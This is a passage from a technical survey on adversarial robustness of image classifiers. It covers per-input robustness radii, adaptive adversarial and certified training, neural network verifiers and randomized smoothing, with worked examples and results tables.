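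They also tested kernel classifiers, which label a point by a weighted vote of all training examples, with weights that decrease with distance. On artificial data with 20% random label errors, a kernel that met their conditions approached the best possible score of 80% on the shrunken regions, though more slowly when the regions were larger. A kernel whose weights decreased too gradually was about as accurate but did worse as the regions grew. The test was small, with three trials of 20 points each, and it required knowing how the data were generated. They note that $V_x$ cannot be computed on real data.

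### When a fixed threshold does no harm

Chowdhury and Urner (2021) independently arrived at the same classifier in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* and used it to find which fixed thresholds are safe. Their margin rate $\Phi(r)$ is the probability that a random input lies within $r$ of that classifier's decision boundary. If the three points on the line are equally likely, $\Phi$ is 0 up to $r=0.5$, then two thirds until $r=19.5$, and 1 from there on.

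Suppose $\Phi(\epsilon)\le t$ for some small $t$. Then the neighborhood preserving classifier's robust accuracy at the threshold $\epsilon$ is at most $t$ below its ordinary accuracy. Since robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, its robust accuracy is within $t$ of the best possible. Conversely, a classifier with the best robust accuracy has ordinary accuracy within $t$ of the best possible. If each input determines its label, the two classifiers also disagree on at most a share $t$ of the inputs. A fixed threshold therefore does little harm if only a small share of the data lies close to the boundary.

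When the threshold is just above that size, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy can differ greatly from the most accurate one. Suppose the point at 20 is removed and the points at 0 and 1 each have probability one half. At a threshold of 0.51, a classifier with its boundary at 0.5 is robust at neither point, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always returns blue has a robust accuracy of 50%, and no classifier does better. But it mislabels the red point, so it disagrees with the most accurate classifier on half the probability mass. Chowdhury and Urner conclude that a learning method that converges to the highest accuracy can't also converge to the highest robust accuracy.

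That claim is too strong for a threshold just above 0.5. A boundary at 0.55 labels both points correctly and also gives a robust accuracy of 50%, because the red point then has a radius of 0.55. The disagreement becomes unavoidable once the threshold reaches 1, when the ball around each point contains the other. Between 0.5 and 1, a classifier can still label both points correctly, but doing so doesn't raise its robust accuracy above 50%.

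The adaptive robust loss instead sets the required size $s(x)$ to the robustness radius of the neighborhood preserving classifier. A classifier fails at $x$ if it mislabels $x$ or changes its label anywhere within distance $s(x)$. On the line, the required sizes are 0.5, 0.5 and 19.5. The value at 20 is almost twice the half-distance radius because the boundary is at 0.5 rather than at 10, the midpoint between 0 and 20. In general, the required size lies between $D(x)/2$ and $D(x)$.

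This test is severe enough that a classifier with its boundary at 0.6 fails it at inputs of both 1 and 20, even though its radius at 20 is 19.4. The cut-off is as sharp as a fixed threshold's, and it depends on the true boundary, which is unknown.

For real datasets, Chowdhury and Urner use the distance $D_S(x)$ to the nearest example in the sample with a different label, and require a constant label within $c\,D_S(x)$ for a chosen $c$. If $c\le 1/2$, balls around examples with different labels cannot overlap, and $c=1/2$ gives the half-distance radius again. Checking a whole ball is hard, so they test random points from it. They also train on such points, giving each the label of the example at the centre, and prove that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way still approaches perfect accuracy if labels are not random. *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Chowdhury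 and Urner, 2022) develops the argument further.

Their experiments used small networks on five artificial patterns in the plane and six small real datasets. On the pattern where varying the radius helped most, the error rate was 21.2% without added points, 9.5% with the best fixed radius, and 4.0% with varying radii. On the real datasets, training with a separate radius for each example gave the lowest or joint lowest error on all six, but the lowest adaptive robust loss on only two. Where it alone had the lowest error, the lead was small enough to be a difference of one or two test examples. The test drew ten random points from each ball, so it is weak evidence of robustness to an adversary who searches for the worst point. They also trained with $c=2/3$, above the value that guarantees no conflicts.

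### Trouble with real data

The theory uses the more probable label at each input, but a dataset contains only recorded labels, which may be wrong. If a blue example at 20.1 is mislabelled red, the half-distance radius at 20 drops from 10 to 0.05. The region $V_{20}$ does not change, because blue is still the more probable label at 20.1. The proof about one-nearest-neighbour classifiers avoids this problem by assuming that labels are never random.

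Missing examples can instead make the radius too large. If red points occasionally occur at 18 but the sample contains none of them, the rule gives a radius of 10 at 20 when the correct value is 1. Adding correctly labelled examples can reduce the measured distances but never increase them, so a finite sample tends to overestimate the radius. Chowdhury and Urner's guarantee requires a sample size that grows faster than exponentially with the number of coordinates and is already in the billions for ten coordinates. Their bound is probably much larger than the sample size actually needed, but images have thousands of coordinates.

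The half-distance rule also has a problem with images, because pixel distance does not reliably reflect a change in meaning. Given the class separation that Yang and colleagues measured, the rule would require an $\ell_\infty$ radius of at least 0.106, or about 27/255, at every CIFAR-10 training image and at least 0.37 at every MNIST training image. Both values exceed the customary thresholds, which the human studies had already found too large for some images. To keep the radius within $h(x)$, the distance to the nearest change in the true label, the rule would need a distance measure that follows human perception.

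A known limit on the attacker also weakens the case for the half-distance rule. If the attacker can move a point by at most 0.4, a threshold of 0.4 does not reduce accuracy, and the extra room around 20 has no practical use. If the attacker can move a point by 2, requiring a radius of only 0.5 at 0 and 1 improves the score but leaves both points just as exposed. The half-distance radius describes how much robustness the data permit, not how much an application needs.

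### Certified training with a radius for each example

Training methods take each radius from the network's current behaviour, which avoids estimating the data distribution. *Adaptive Certified Training* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2023) uses a certified radius, recomputed for each example at every training step.

Their certificate comes from interval bound propagation. It starts with the interval from $x_j-r$ to $x_j+r$ for each coordinate and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer. A linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$ turns intervals with centres $m$ and half-widths $h$ into intervals with centres $Wm+b$ and half-widths $|W|h$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. An activation function that never decreases simply applies to both ends. The last layer yields an upper bound $\overline f_i$ and a lower bound $\underline f_i$ on the score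 of every label $i$ across the $\ell_\infty$ ball. For an example with true label $y$, the quantity

$$R(x,r)=\max_{i\neq y}\overline f_i(x,r)-\underline f_y(x,r)$$

is negative only if the true label provably wins throughout the ball.

Nurlanov and colleagues prove that $R$ is continuous and never decreases as $r$ grows, so the certified radius is the smallest $r$ at which $R=0$. For the linear classifier with two labels, a score lead of 1 and a weight difference of $(3,4)$, $R=7r-1$ if the losing label's score is constant. This is zero at $r=1/7$, the exact $\ell_\infty$ radius. In a deep network, the intervals are usually too wide, so the certified radius is smaller than the true one.

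A standard root-finding routine locates the radius, and two iterations turn out to be enough. The method then evaluates the training loss on the worst-case scores at that radius. This pushes the radius outwards because, for network parameters $\theta$ and certified radius $r^*$,

$$\frac{\partial r^*}{\partial\theta}=-\frac{\partial R/\partial\theta}{\partial R/\partial r}.$$

The denominator is positive, so a change to the network that lowers $R$ at the current radius makes the radius grow. A misclassified example has radius zero and receives ordinary training. No radius may exceed a common cap, which rises gradually early in training.

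The table compares the method with FastIBP, which uses the same bounds but one radius for all inputs. "Tuned" means that Nurlanov and colleagues chose the weight of the ordinary training loss to get the best combination of accuracy and mean radius.

| Dataset and cap | Training method | Accuracy | Mean certified radius, as a share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | FastIBP | 97.61% | 94.69% |
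| | Adaptive | 98.42% | 95.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 8.8/255 | Ordinary | 91.84% | almost 0 |
| | FastIBP | 48.94% | 41.23% |
| | FastIBP, tuned | 62.84% | 40.70% |
| | Adaptive | 62.21% | 41.80% |
| | Adaptive, tuned | 64.63% | 41.20% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Ordinary | 46.09% | almost 0 |
| | FastIBP, tuned | 30.67% | 19.90% |
| | Adaptive, tuned | 32.66% | 21.38% |

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive method is 13 percentage points more accurate than FastIBP without tuning, but less than 2 points more accurate when both are tuned. Most of the 13-point gap therefore comes from giving the ordinary loss more weight, which is also possible with a fixed radius. The benefit is clearer for networks that have to stay accurate. At 75% accuracy, the mean certified radius is 18% of the cap (roughly 1.6/255) with adaptive training and 9% (roughly 0.8/255) with FastIBP. Each adaptive training step takes about 3.3 times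 as long.

The comparison uses the mean certified radius, which the method also tries to increase, but a higher mean does not imply better protection at the inputs that need it. If the boundary in the line example is at some $b$ between 0 and 1, the three radii are $b$, $1-b$ and $20-b$. Their sum, $21-b$, is largest when the boundary is next to the red point. With each radius capped at 2, the sum is 3 wherever the boundary lies. Only a cap of 0.5 makes the sum largest at $b=0.5$ alone, and that cap is the largest fixed threshold the data allow. Training on a classification loss does not maximise this sum exactly, but the example shows why the cap matters even when every input has its own radius.

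### Earlier methods based on attacks

The idea of training at the network's own radius predates the certified version. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) also tried to increase each correctly classified example's distance to the decision boundary, up to a cap. They proved that lowering the loss at the nearest point where the label changes moves the boundary away from the example. To find that point, they run an attack at some initial size, then use repeated halving to search along the attack's direction for where the label flips. The distance to the point they find is an upper bound on the radius, whereas Nurlanov and colleagues use a lower bound.

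Ding and colleagues also explained that training at a fixed threshold increases a lower bound on an example's radius when the threshold is smaller than the radius, and an upper bound when it is larger. They report that their method matched the best networks trained at carefully chosen thresholds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without needing that choice. They call the network's current radius the "correct" threshold for each example, but it is correct only for that network at that point in training, and it isn't tied to the distance between classes.

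Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, suspected that a uniform radius hurts accuracy by forcing large margins around examples close to another class, which distorts the decision boundary. Their method gives each training example its own radius and revises it after every pass through the data. According to *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023), the radius grows by a constant factor if the attack at the current radius fails and shrinks by a constant factor if it succeeds. Balaji and colleagues report better accuracy on unperturbed images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with a marginal drop in robustness.

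This drawback is expected, because an example that is hard to defend gets a smaller radius, which reduces the pressure on the network to defend it. Some of these examples lie close to another class, but the network may simply not have learned others yet, and the update rule reduces the radius in both cases.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) proposed customized adversarial training, which adjusts both the radius and the label for each example. It stops enlarging an example's perturbation once the network misclassifies the result. It also replaces the single certain label with a target that gives some weight to other classes. That weight depends on the size of the perturbation, because a heavily perturbed image may no longer clearly belong to its original class. Cheng and colleagues reported the best robust accuracy at the time, and training took about as long as standard adversarial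 training.

Later work has more often applied these methods than tested whether their radii are right. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) uses customized adversarial training for networks that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) examines a possible side effect of training with individual radii. Recourse is the change a person must make to reverse a model's decision, such as a refused loan, and pushing the decision boundary away from people's data could make that change harder. Other researchers learn a noise level for each input in randomized smoothing or use training objectives that tolerate a small probability of failure.

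Fixed thresholds remain common in adversarial training. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), which aims to improve the balance between accuracy and robustness, trains at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 128/255 for $\ell_2$ and describes this set-up as common practice. Teymourian and colleagues also train each network at a single threshold. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy on unperturbed images falls from 87.85% for a network trained at 4/255 to 79.90% at 8/255 and 67.66% at 16/255. Individual radii are meant to avoid part of this loss. A fair test would need to compare both kinds of training on the same networks, using required radii chosen independently of both methods.

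## How is the robustness radius of one input computed?

A required radius for each input is useful only if someone can measure the network's actual radius there. The methods below do this without random noise; certificates that use noise come later. Most prove that the label cannot change within some distance of the input, and the slowest find the exact radius.

### A bound from the steepness of the scores

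The cheapest proof relies on a limit to how fast the scores can change. Let $F(x)$ be the vector of a network's scores. A Lipschitz constant $L$ is a number for which

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

at every input and for every perturbation. Let $c$ be the label with the highest score and $m$ its lead over the runner-up. The lead of $c$ over another label $j$ equals $\langle e_c-e_j,F(x)\rangle$, where $e_c$ has a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $e_c-e_j$ has length $\sqrt2$, so a perturbation can cut the lead by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. The label therefore cannot change until

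$$\|\delta\|_2\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a lead of 3 and $L=2$, this gives a certified radius of $3/2.83\approx1.06$.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a factor of 2 instead of $\sqrt2$. This version applies when $L$ limits each score separately, so one score could fall at the full rate while another rises just as fast. The same numbers then give a radius of only 0.75.

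A small enough $L$ is hard to find. A common approach is to take the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector and multiply these factors. The product is usually too large, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. If each of ten layers contributes a factor 1.5 times larger than necessary, $L$ is 58 times too large and the certified radius is 58 times too small. Designers can avoid this by building a network from layers that shrink differences, as Troxell and colleagues do for some of their test cases, but most networks are not built that way.

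### Bounds carried through the layers

Bound propagation instead follows one particular ball through the network. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, is the one that adaptive certified training uses. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how it works and where it loses precision:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

The function $\max(0,z)$, called a ReLU, is the most common activation function in the networks that people verify. Label A has the score $0.6+h_1$ and label B has the score $h_2$. At the input $(0.2,\,0)$, the hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ both equal 0.2, so A's score is 0.6 higher than B's.

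The table shows the intervals for $\ell_\infty$ balls of two sizes around this input.

| Quantity | Size 0.15 | Size 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| $x_2$ | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| $x_1+x_2$, and also $x_1-x_2$ | −0.1 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 |
| $h_1$, and also $h_2$ | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Score of A | 0.6 to 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Score of B | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
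| Lower bound on A's lead | 0.1 | −0.1 |

At radius 0.15 the bound is positive, which proves that A wins throughout the ball. A also wins throughout the ball of radius 0.25, but the bound there is negative and so can't prove it. The intervals combine A's lowest score, which occurs when $x_1$ is small, with B's highest score, which occurs when $x_1$ is large, and no single input gives both. Intervals can therefore certify this input only up to 0.2, although its robustness radius is 0.3.

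Tighter methods such as CROWN keep track of how each unit depends on the input. They enclose every ReLU between two straight lines. On the range from −0.3 to 0.7, $\max(0,z)$ lies above the line $0.7z$ and below the line $0.7(z+0.3)$. Using the lower line for $h_1$ and the upper line for $h_2$ gives

$$\text{lead of A}\ \ge\ 0.6+0.7(x_1+x_2)-0.7(x_1-x_2+0.3)=0.39+1.4\,x_2 .$$

The terms in $x_1$ cancel. Since $x_2$ is at least −0.25, the lead is at least 0.04, so this method certifies the perturbation size at which the interval method failed. It can no longer certify sizes from just below 0.27 upward, because the lines only approximate the ReLU.

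### Exact answers

A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so if a verifier splits the ball according to which hidden units are positive, it can solve a linear problem exactly on each piece. When both units in the small network are positive, A's lead is $0.6+2x_2$, and its minimum over a ball of size $r$ is $0.6-2r$. The other three combinations never give a smaller lead, so the radius is exactly 0.3.

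A method is called complete if it always reaches the right answer, given enough time. Interval bounds and straight-line bounds are incomplete, because they can fail to certify an input that is robust. Complete methods can be slow, because the number of pieces to check can double with every hidden unit whose sign varies within the ball. Branch-and-bound verifiers reduce the work by splitting only where faster bounds have failed. Mixed-integer programming instead represents the sign of each such unit by a variable that is either 0 or 1. Troxell and colleagues use it to compute exact radii. For each competing label, they find the smallest perturbation that makes its score equal the predicted label's, and the radius is the size of the smallest of these perturbations.

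Most verifiers only check whether the classifier is robust at a given perturbation size, but bisection can find the radius from these checks. Balls around the same input are nested, so a proof at one size covers every smaller size, and an adversarial example at one size also lies in every larger ball. The true result can therefore change only once as the size grows. Suppose the radius is 0.13 and the search starts with the range 0 to 0.4. The verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.2, a proof at 0.1, an adversarial example at 0.15 and a proof at 0.125. Each call halves the range, so narrowing it to less than 0.002 takes eight calls ($0.4/2^7\approx0.0031$ and $0.4/2^8\approx0.0016$).

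An incomplete verifier can replace the complete one if the search treats each failed proof as a "no". The largest perturbation size with a robustness proof is still a valid certified radius.

If a call times out, the search can't tell which half of the interval contains the radius. For example, if every call between 0.125 and 0.15 times out, the search is left with a proof of robustness at 0.125 and an adversarial example at 0.15. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, call the robustness radius critical epsilon and estimate it by the largest tested size for which they have a proof, which here is 0.125.

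They ran this search on 12 MNIST networks, with 200 candidate sizes between 0.001 and 0.399 and a limit of one hour per call. On the training images, the search took 12.68 calls per input on average instead of eight, and 74 in the worst case, because it had to try other sizes when calls failed. Each input took 2.8 hours of processor time on average.

Running several calls at once shortens the wait. A proof at one perturbation size makes calls at smaller sizes unnecessary, and an adversarial example makes calls at larger sizes unnecessary. With two parallel calls, the average wait fell from 2.7 to 1.9 hours. With eight, it fell to 1.2 hours, but total processor time rose to 7.6 hours.

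### The gap between proof and attack

For larger networks, the search often ends with a wide bracket between the largest proven size and the smallest size with an adversarial example. The table shows results from Bosman and colleagues for test images. The third column gives the share of searches in which a call failed inside the bracket. The last column gives the bracket's average width, excluding inputs for which every call failed.

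| Network | Training | Failed call inside the bracket | Every call failed | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ordinary | 5% | 0% | 0.002 |
| | adversarial | 35% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | ordinary | 76% | 0% | 0.012 |
| | adversarial | 98% | 0% | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.007 |
| | adversarial | 51% | 47% | 0.046 |

In the last row the average gap is about 12/255, wider than the customary threshold of 8/255. For many of those images the search cannot determine whether the network is robust at that threshold. Adversarial training widens the gap in all three pairs, so robustness is harder to measure in the more robust networks. Training on provable bounds can narrow the gap. The same convolutional MNIST architecture had an average gap of only 0.006 after training with DiffAI, which includes such bounds in the loss.

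The search does not show whether the gap comes mainly from a weak attack or a weak proof. The two errors have different causes and may differ in size, so placing the radius at the midpoint would be a guess.

Combining verifiers can narrow the gap. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) run a faster verifier first and send only the inputs it fails to certify to a slower one, since one valid proof is enough. In their MNIST example, the faster method certified 14% of images and the slower one 22%, while attacks showed that robust accuracy could be at most 48%. Together the two methods certified 36% in 72 minutes, compared with 156 minutes for the slower method alone. The combined share equals the sum of the two, which implies that no image passed both checks. In theory the slower method is tighter and should certify every image the faster one does, but Maleki and Adibi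 report that it often failed to converge. The combination still leaves 12% of the images neither certified nor successfully attacked.

The gap also tends to widen with the size of the perturbation. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness to changes in a limited number of pixels, regardless of how much each one changes. For a network with 512 neurons, it certified 90 of 100 images against changes to three pixels, and the other 10 had known adversarial examples of that size. At six pixels, it certified 29 of the 46 images without a known adversarial example. Robust accuracy on this sample is therefore 90% at three pixels and between 29% and 46% at six. An older verifier certified 13 images at six pixels, so much of the gap it left came from its proof method.

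According to Troxell and colleagues, verifiers can now handle networks with millions of parameters, but the proofs depend on software that may contain errors. The annual verification competition has no independent record of the right answers. When tools disagree because of rounding, the competition decides by majority vote, and when no tool finds a valid adversarial example, it counts the input as robust.

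To test verifiers, Troxell and colleagues build networks whose robustness can be proved with a short argument. One design uses pairs of ReLUs with the same input $s$ and two offsets $b>c$. The difference $\max(0,s+b)-\max(0,s+c)$ can never be negative, but a verifier that bounds the two units separately may treat negative values as possible. The tests exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error in popular verifiers. A certified radius that barely exceeds the perturbation size of interest is therefore worth checking with a second verifier.

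### What measured radii look like across a test set

The results are clearest for the 12 MNIST networks, because almost all of their brackets are tight. For each network, Bosman and colleagues used the images it classified correctly among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. Only 61 of the 2,301 searches had a failed call inside the bracket.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve, so most radii are fairly small and a few are much larger. The radii on training and test images did not differ significantly. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead reported that the radii themselves followed a bell curve in 25 of 34 networks, but they used incomplete proofs and a different statistical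 test. Both groups had about 100 radii per network, enough to reject a badly wrong curve but not to choose between two plausible ones. Neither shape seems to hold for all networks, since the radii of most adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues examined did not fit a log-normal curve.

These distributions also confirm, with proofs, that the ranking of networks by robustness can reverse when the threshold changes. At a threshold of 0.012, the MNIST network with the highest median radius was robust on 93% of its correctly classified training images, while another network was robust on 100% of its own. At 0.04, the first network was ahead by 66% to 49%.

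Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, summarise the distribution of radii by a low quantile, such as the perturbation size that 95% of correctly classified inputs withstand. The user then chooses an acceptable failure rate instead of a threshold, and they argue that failure rates are more familiar to engineers. In their experiments, reliably identifying the more robust of two networks took at least 200 radii, or 100 if one assumes a log-normal distribution, which is doubtful for adversarially trained networks. At the average time per radius measured on the 12 MNIST networks, computing 100 radii takes about 280 hours of processor time.

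An image's robustness radius depends on both the image and the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked images by radius and compared the rankings between pairs of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some images therefore tend to have smaller radii across networks, but for one pair of networks the correlation on test images was only 0.13. For MNIST classifiers, Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distribution of radii usually differs significantly from one class to another.

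### Correcting for difficult inputs

If some images are harder than others, the mean radius depends on which images happen to be in the test set. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, propose dividing each radius by a measure of how easy the input is. Let $u_i$ be the probability that the network assigns to the true label of input $i$. Their score, which they write in terms of the loss $-\log u_i$, is

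$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r(x_i)}{\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}},$$

where a misclassified input has a radius of zero. The motivation comes from logistic regression with two labels. There the denominator equals the lead of the winning label, and the $\ell_2$ radius is proportional to that lead, as in any linear classifier with two labels. For a weight difference of $(3,4)$, leads of 1 and 3 give radii of 0.2 and 0.6. Both ratios are 0.2, so the choice of correctly classified inputs no longer matters.

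For deep networks the cancellation is only approximate. Giraudon and colleagues took 100 validation images and compared the 50 with the lowest loss to the 50 with the highest. On CIFAR-10 the mean radius of the low-loss half was about 2.6 times that of the high-loss half, while the corrected scores differed by a factor of about 1.3. On MNIST the factors were about 2.2 and 1.2. They estimated the radii by trying up to 5,000 random directions at each perturbation size. A random direction rarely leads to the nearest change of label, so the estimated radii are probably too large.

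The correction has a more basic weakness, because the measure of difficulty comes from the classifier under test. If a two-label classifier's scores are all halved, every label and every radius stays the same, yet $R$ doubles. A less confident network can thus look more robust. This may partly explain why adversarial training tripled the mean radius in the CIFAR-10 comparison but multiplied the corrected score by six. The formula can also fail with more than two labels. If a network correctly chooses a label with a probability of 40%, the denominator is negative, and at exactly 50% it is zero. Measuring difficulty with human raters or a separate group of networks would avoid the dependence on the tested classifier's confidence.

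### The radius as a sign of confidence

Misclassified inputs tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so a small radius can be a sign that a prediction is wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore check each input while the network is in use and reject it if its certified radius is below a cut-off. Each check requires one verifier call. Complete verification took 11 seconds per call even on a network with about 100 neurons. An incomplete method took less than one second, and the nonzero radii it certified were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones.

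The table shows the share of inputs rejected for a convolutional MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy, based on 100 inputs of each kind. The last column is for adversarial examples made by the fast gradient sign method with a step of 0.1.

| Cut-off | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% |

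These rates imply that, at a cut-off of 0.010, the check would reject about 104 of the 138 errors among 10,000 ordinary test images, along with about 296 correct predictions. Accuracy on the accepted images would rise to about 99.6%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of sending a rejected image to a person.

The method did much worse on a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 73.66%. The average certified radius was 0.0017 both for correctly classified images and for adversarial examples made with a step of 0.1. Attacks that minimize the change to the input produce examples just past the decision boundary, where the radius is tiny, so these examples are the easiest to detect. An attacker who knows about the check can push examples further into the wrong class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but believe that such examples are hard to find for accurate networks. They did not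 test an attack designed to evade the check.

Yan and Weng use the radius to detect ordinary mistakes, and they estimate it without a proven guarantee to gain speed. Their fastest method picks one attack direction and measures the score of each label at the input and at a point 0.01 along that direction. It then extrapolates each score linearly and records the distance at which another label's score would exceed the predicted label's. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the radius, but they found that detection depends little on the accuracy of the estimate. This method was 46.5 times faster than standard attacks that search for minimal perturbations.

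They judge the signal by the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a larger radius than a randomly chosen wrong one. This was 0.829 for an ordinary 18-layer network and 0.825 after adversarial training. Adversarial training did not make mistakes easier to spot because it enlarges the radii of both groups. Their training method, RAT, trains on the worst nearby point when the network classifies an example correctly and on the most favourable nearby point when it does not. This moves the decision boundary away from correct predictions and leaves wrong ones close to it. They report that RAT reduces the false positive rate by up to 21.62% at a setting that accepts 95% of correct predictions.

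The main objection to these uses is that a large radius does not make a prediction correct. A classifier that returns "cat" for every image has an unlimited radius at every input. A proof that the label stays the same within 0.1 can hold even when the label is wrong. Such cases are common in practice. At a cut-off of 0.010, a quarter of the misclassified MNIST images passed the check of Liu and colleagues. In about one in six of the pairs that Yan and Weng compared, the wrong prediction had the larger radius.

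## Why can the noise in randomized smoothing not simply be tuned to each input?

Verifiers trace a ball through the layers of a network, so their proofs get slower or looser as the network grows. Randomized smoothing instead uses only the network's labels for many noisy copies of an input, and it converts the most common label's share into a certified radius.

### The vote and its radius

Let $f$ be the base classifier and $\sigma$ the noise level. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often when every coordinate of the input receives independent Gaussian noise:

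$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The leading-class probability $p_A$ is the probability of the winning label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $p_A$ exceeds one half, $g$ returns the same label at every point whose $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ is less than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

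Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is $0.25\times2.33=0.58$. With $\sigma=1$ and $p_A=0.80$, it is $1\times0.84=0.84$. The second radius is larger, even though the vote is less decisive, because the noise is stronger.

Even with a fixed noise level, the certified radius varies from input to input. At $\sigma=0.25$, inputs with $p_A$ of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99 have certified radii of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.58. Input-dependent smoothing also varies the noise level.

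The radius formula comes from a worst case. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$, and the proof uses only one fact about $f$, that label A has probability $p_A$ around $x$. Suppose an adversary could design the rest of $f$. The best strategy is to give the other label, B, to the points whose probability grows most when the centre moves. At a point $z$, the density after the move divided by the density before it is

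$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\langle\delta,\,z-x\rangle}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The region of B is therefore a half-space, everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Since B has probability $1-p_A$ before the move, the boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from $x$. B wins the vote only if the centre crosses it. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p_A=0.99$, a perturbation of 0.5 leaves A with at least 63% of the vote, while one of 0.6 could reduce its share to 47%.

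Cohen and colleagues also proved that $p_A$ alone cannot justify a larger radius, because this worst-case $f$ is consistent with it. If $f$ is linear and the input is at distance $D$ from the decision boundary, $p_A$ is $\Phi(D/\sigma)$, so $\sigma$ cancels in the formula and $R=D$ at any noise level. Tuning the noise would therefore not increase $R$ for a linear classifier if $p_A$ were known exactly. Tuning matters because networks can have curved boundaries and because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network.

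The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has an $\ell_2$ length of about 14, which is about 24 times the certified radius of 0.58. A network trained without noise classifies such images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on images with the same amount of noise.

### A ceiling set by the number of samples

To estimate $p_A$, Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading label, then 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower bound on its probability. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The bound is too high with probability at most $\alpha=0.001$, where the probability is over the random sampling of the noise, not over the perturbations within the radius.

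Even a unanimous vote does not prove that $p_A=1$. If the true probability were $q$, all $n$ samples would return A with probability $q^n$. The data rule out only those values of $q$ for which this is less than $\alpha$, so the lower bound cannot exceed $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the certified radius cannot exceed

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With 10,000 samples and an error rate of 0.001, the bound on $p_A$ is at most 0.9993, which limits the radius to about $3.2\,\sigma$. With 100,000 samples the limit is $3.8\,\sigma$, and a million samples raise it only to about $4.3\,\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a graphics card to process one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) saves time by varying the number of samples for each input without changing the noise. According to the paper,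 cutting the number equally for all inputs shrinks the radii unpredictably.

The ceiling explains why certified accuracy curves often drop suddenly to zero. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) tested ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 with noise levels up to 0.5, for which the ceiling is 1.91. The best certified accuracy fell from 3.3% at a radius of 1.75 to zero at 2.0. On ImageNet, with noise levels up to 1, the ceiling is 3.81, and certified accuracy fell from 8.6% at 3.5 to zero at 4.0. Some of the images certified at 3.5 probably have larger radii than the samples can prove.

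A higher noise level increases the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to recognise. The table shows the noise level that gave Cohen and colleagues the highest certified accuracy at each radius on ImageNet.

| Radius | Certified accuracy at that radius | Best noise level | Accuracy on unperturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.25 | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.50 | 57% |
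| 2.0 | 19% | 0.50 | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 1.00 | 44% |

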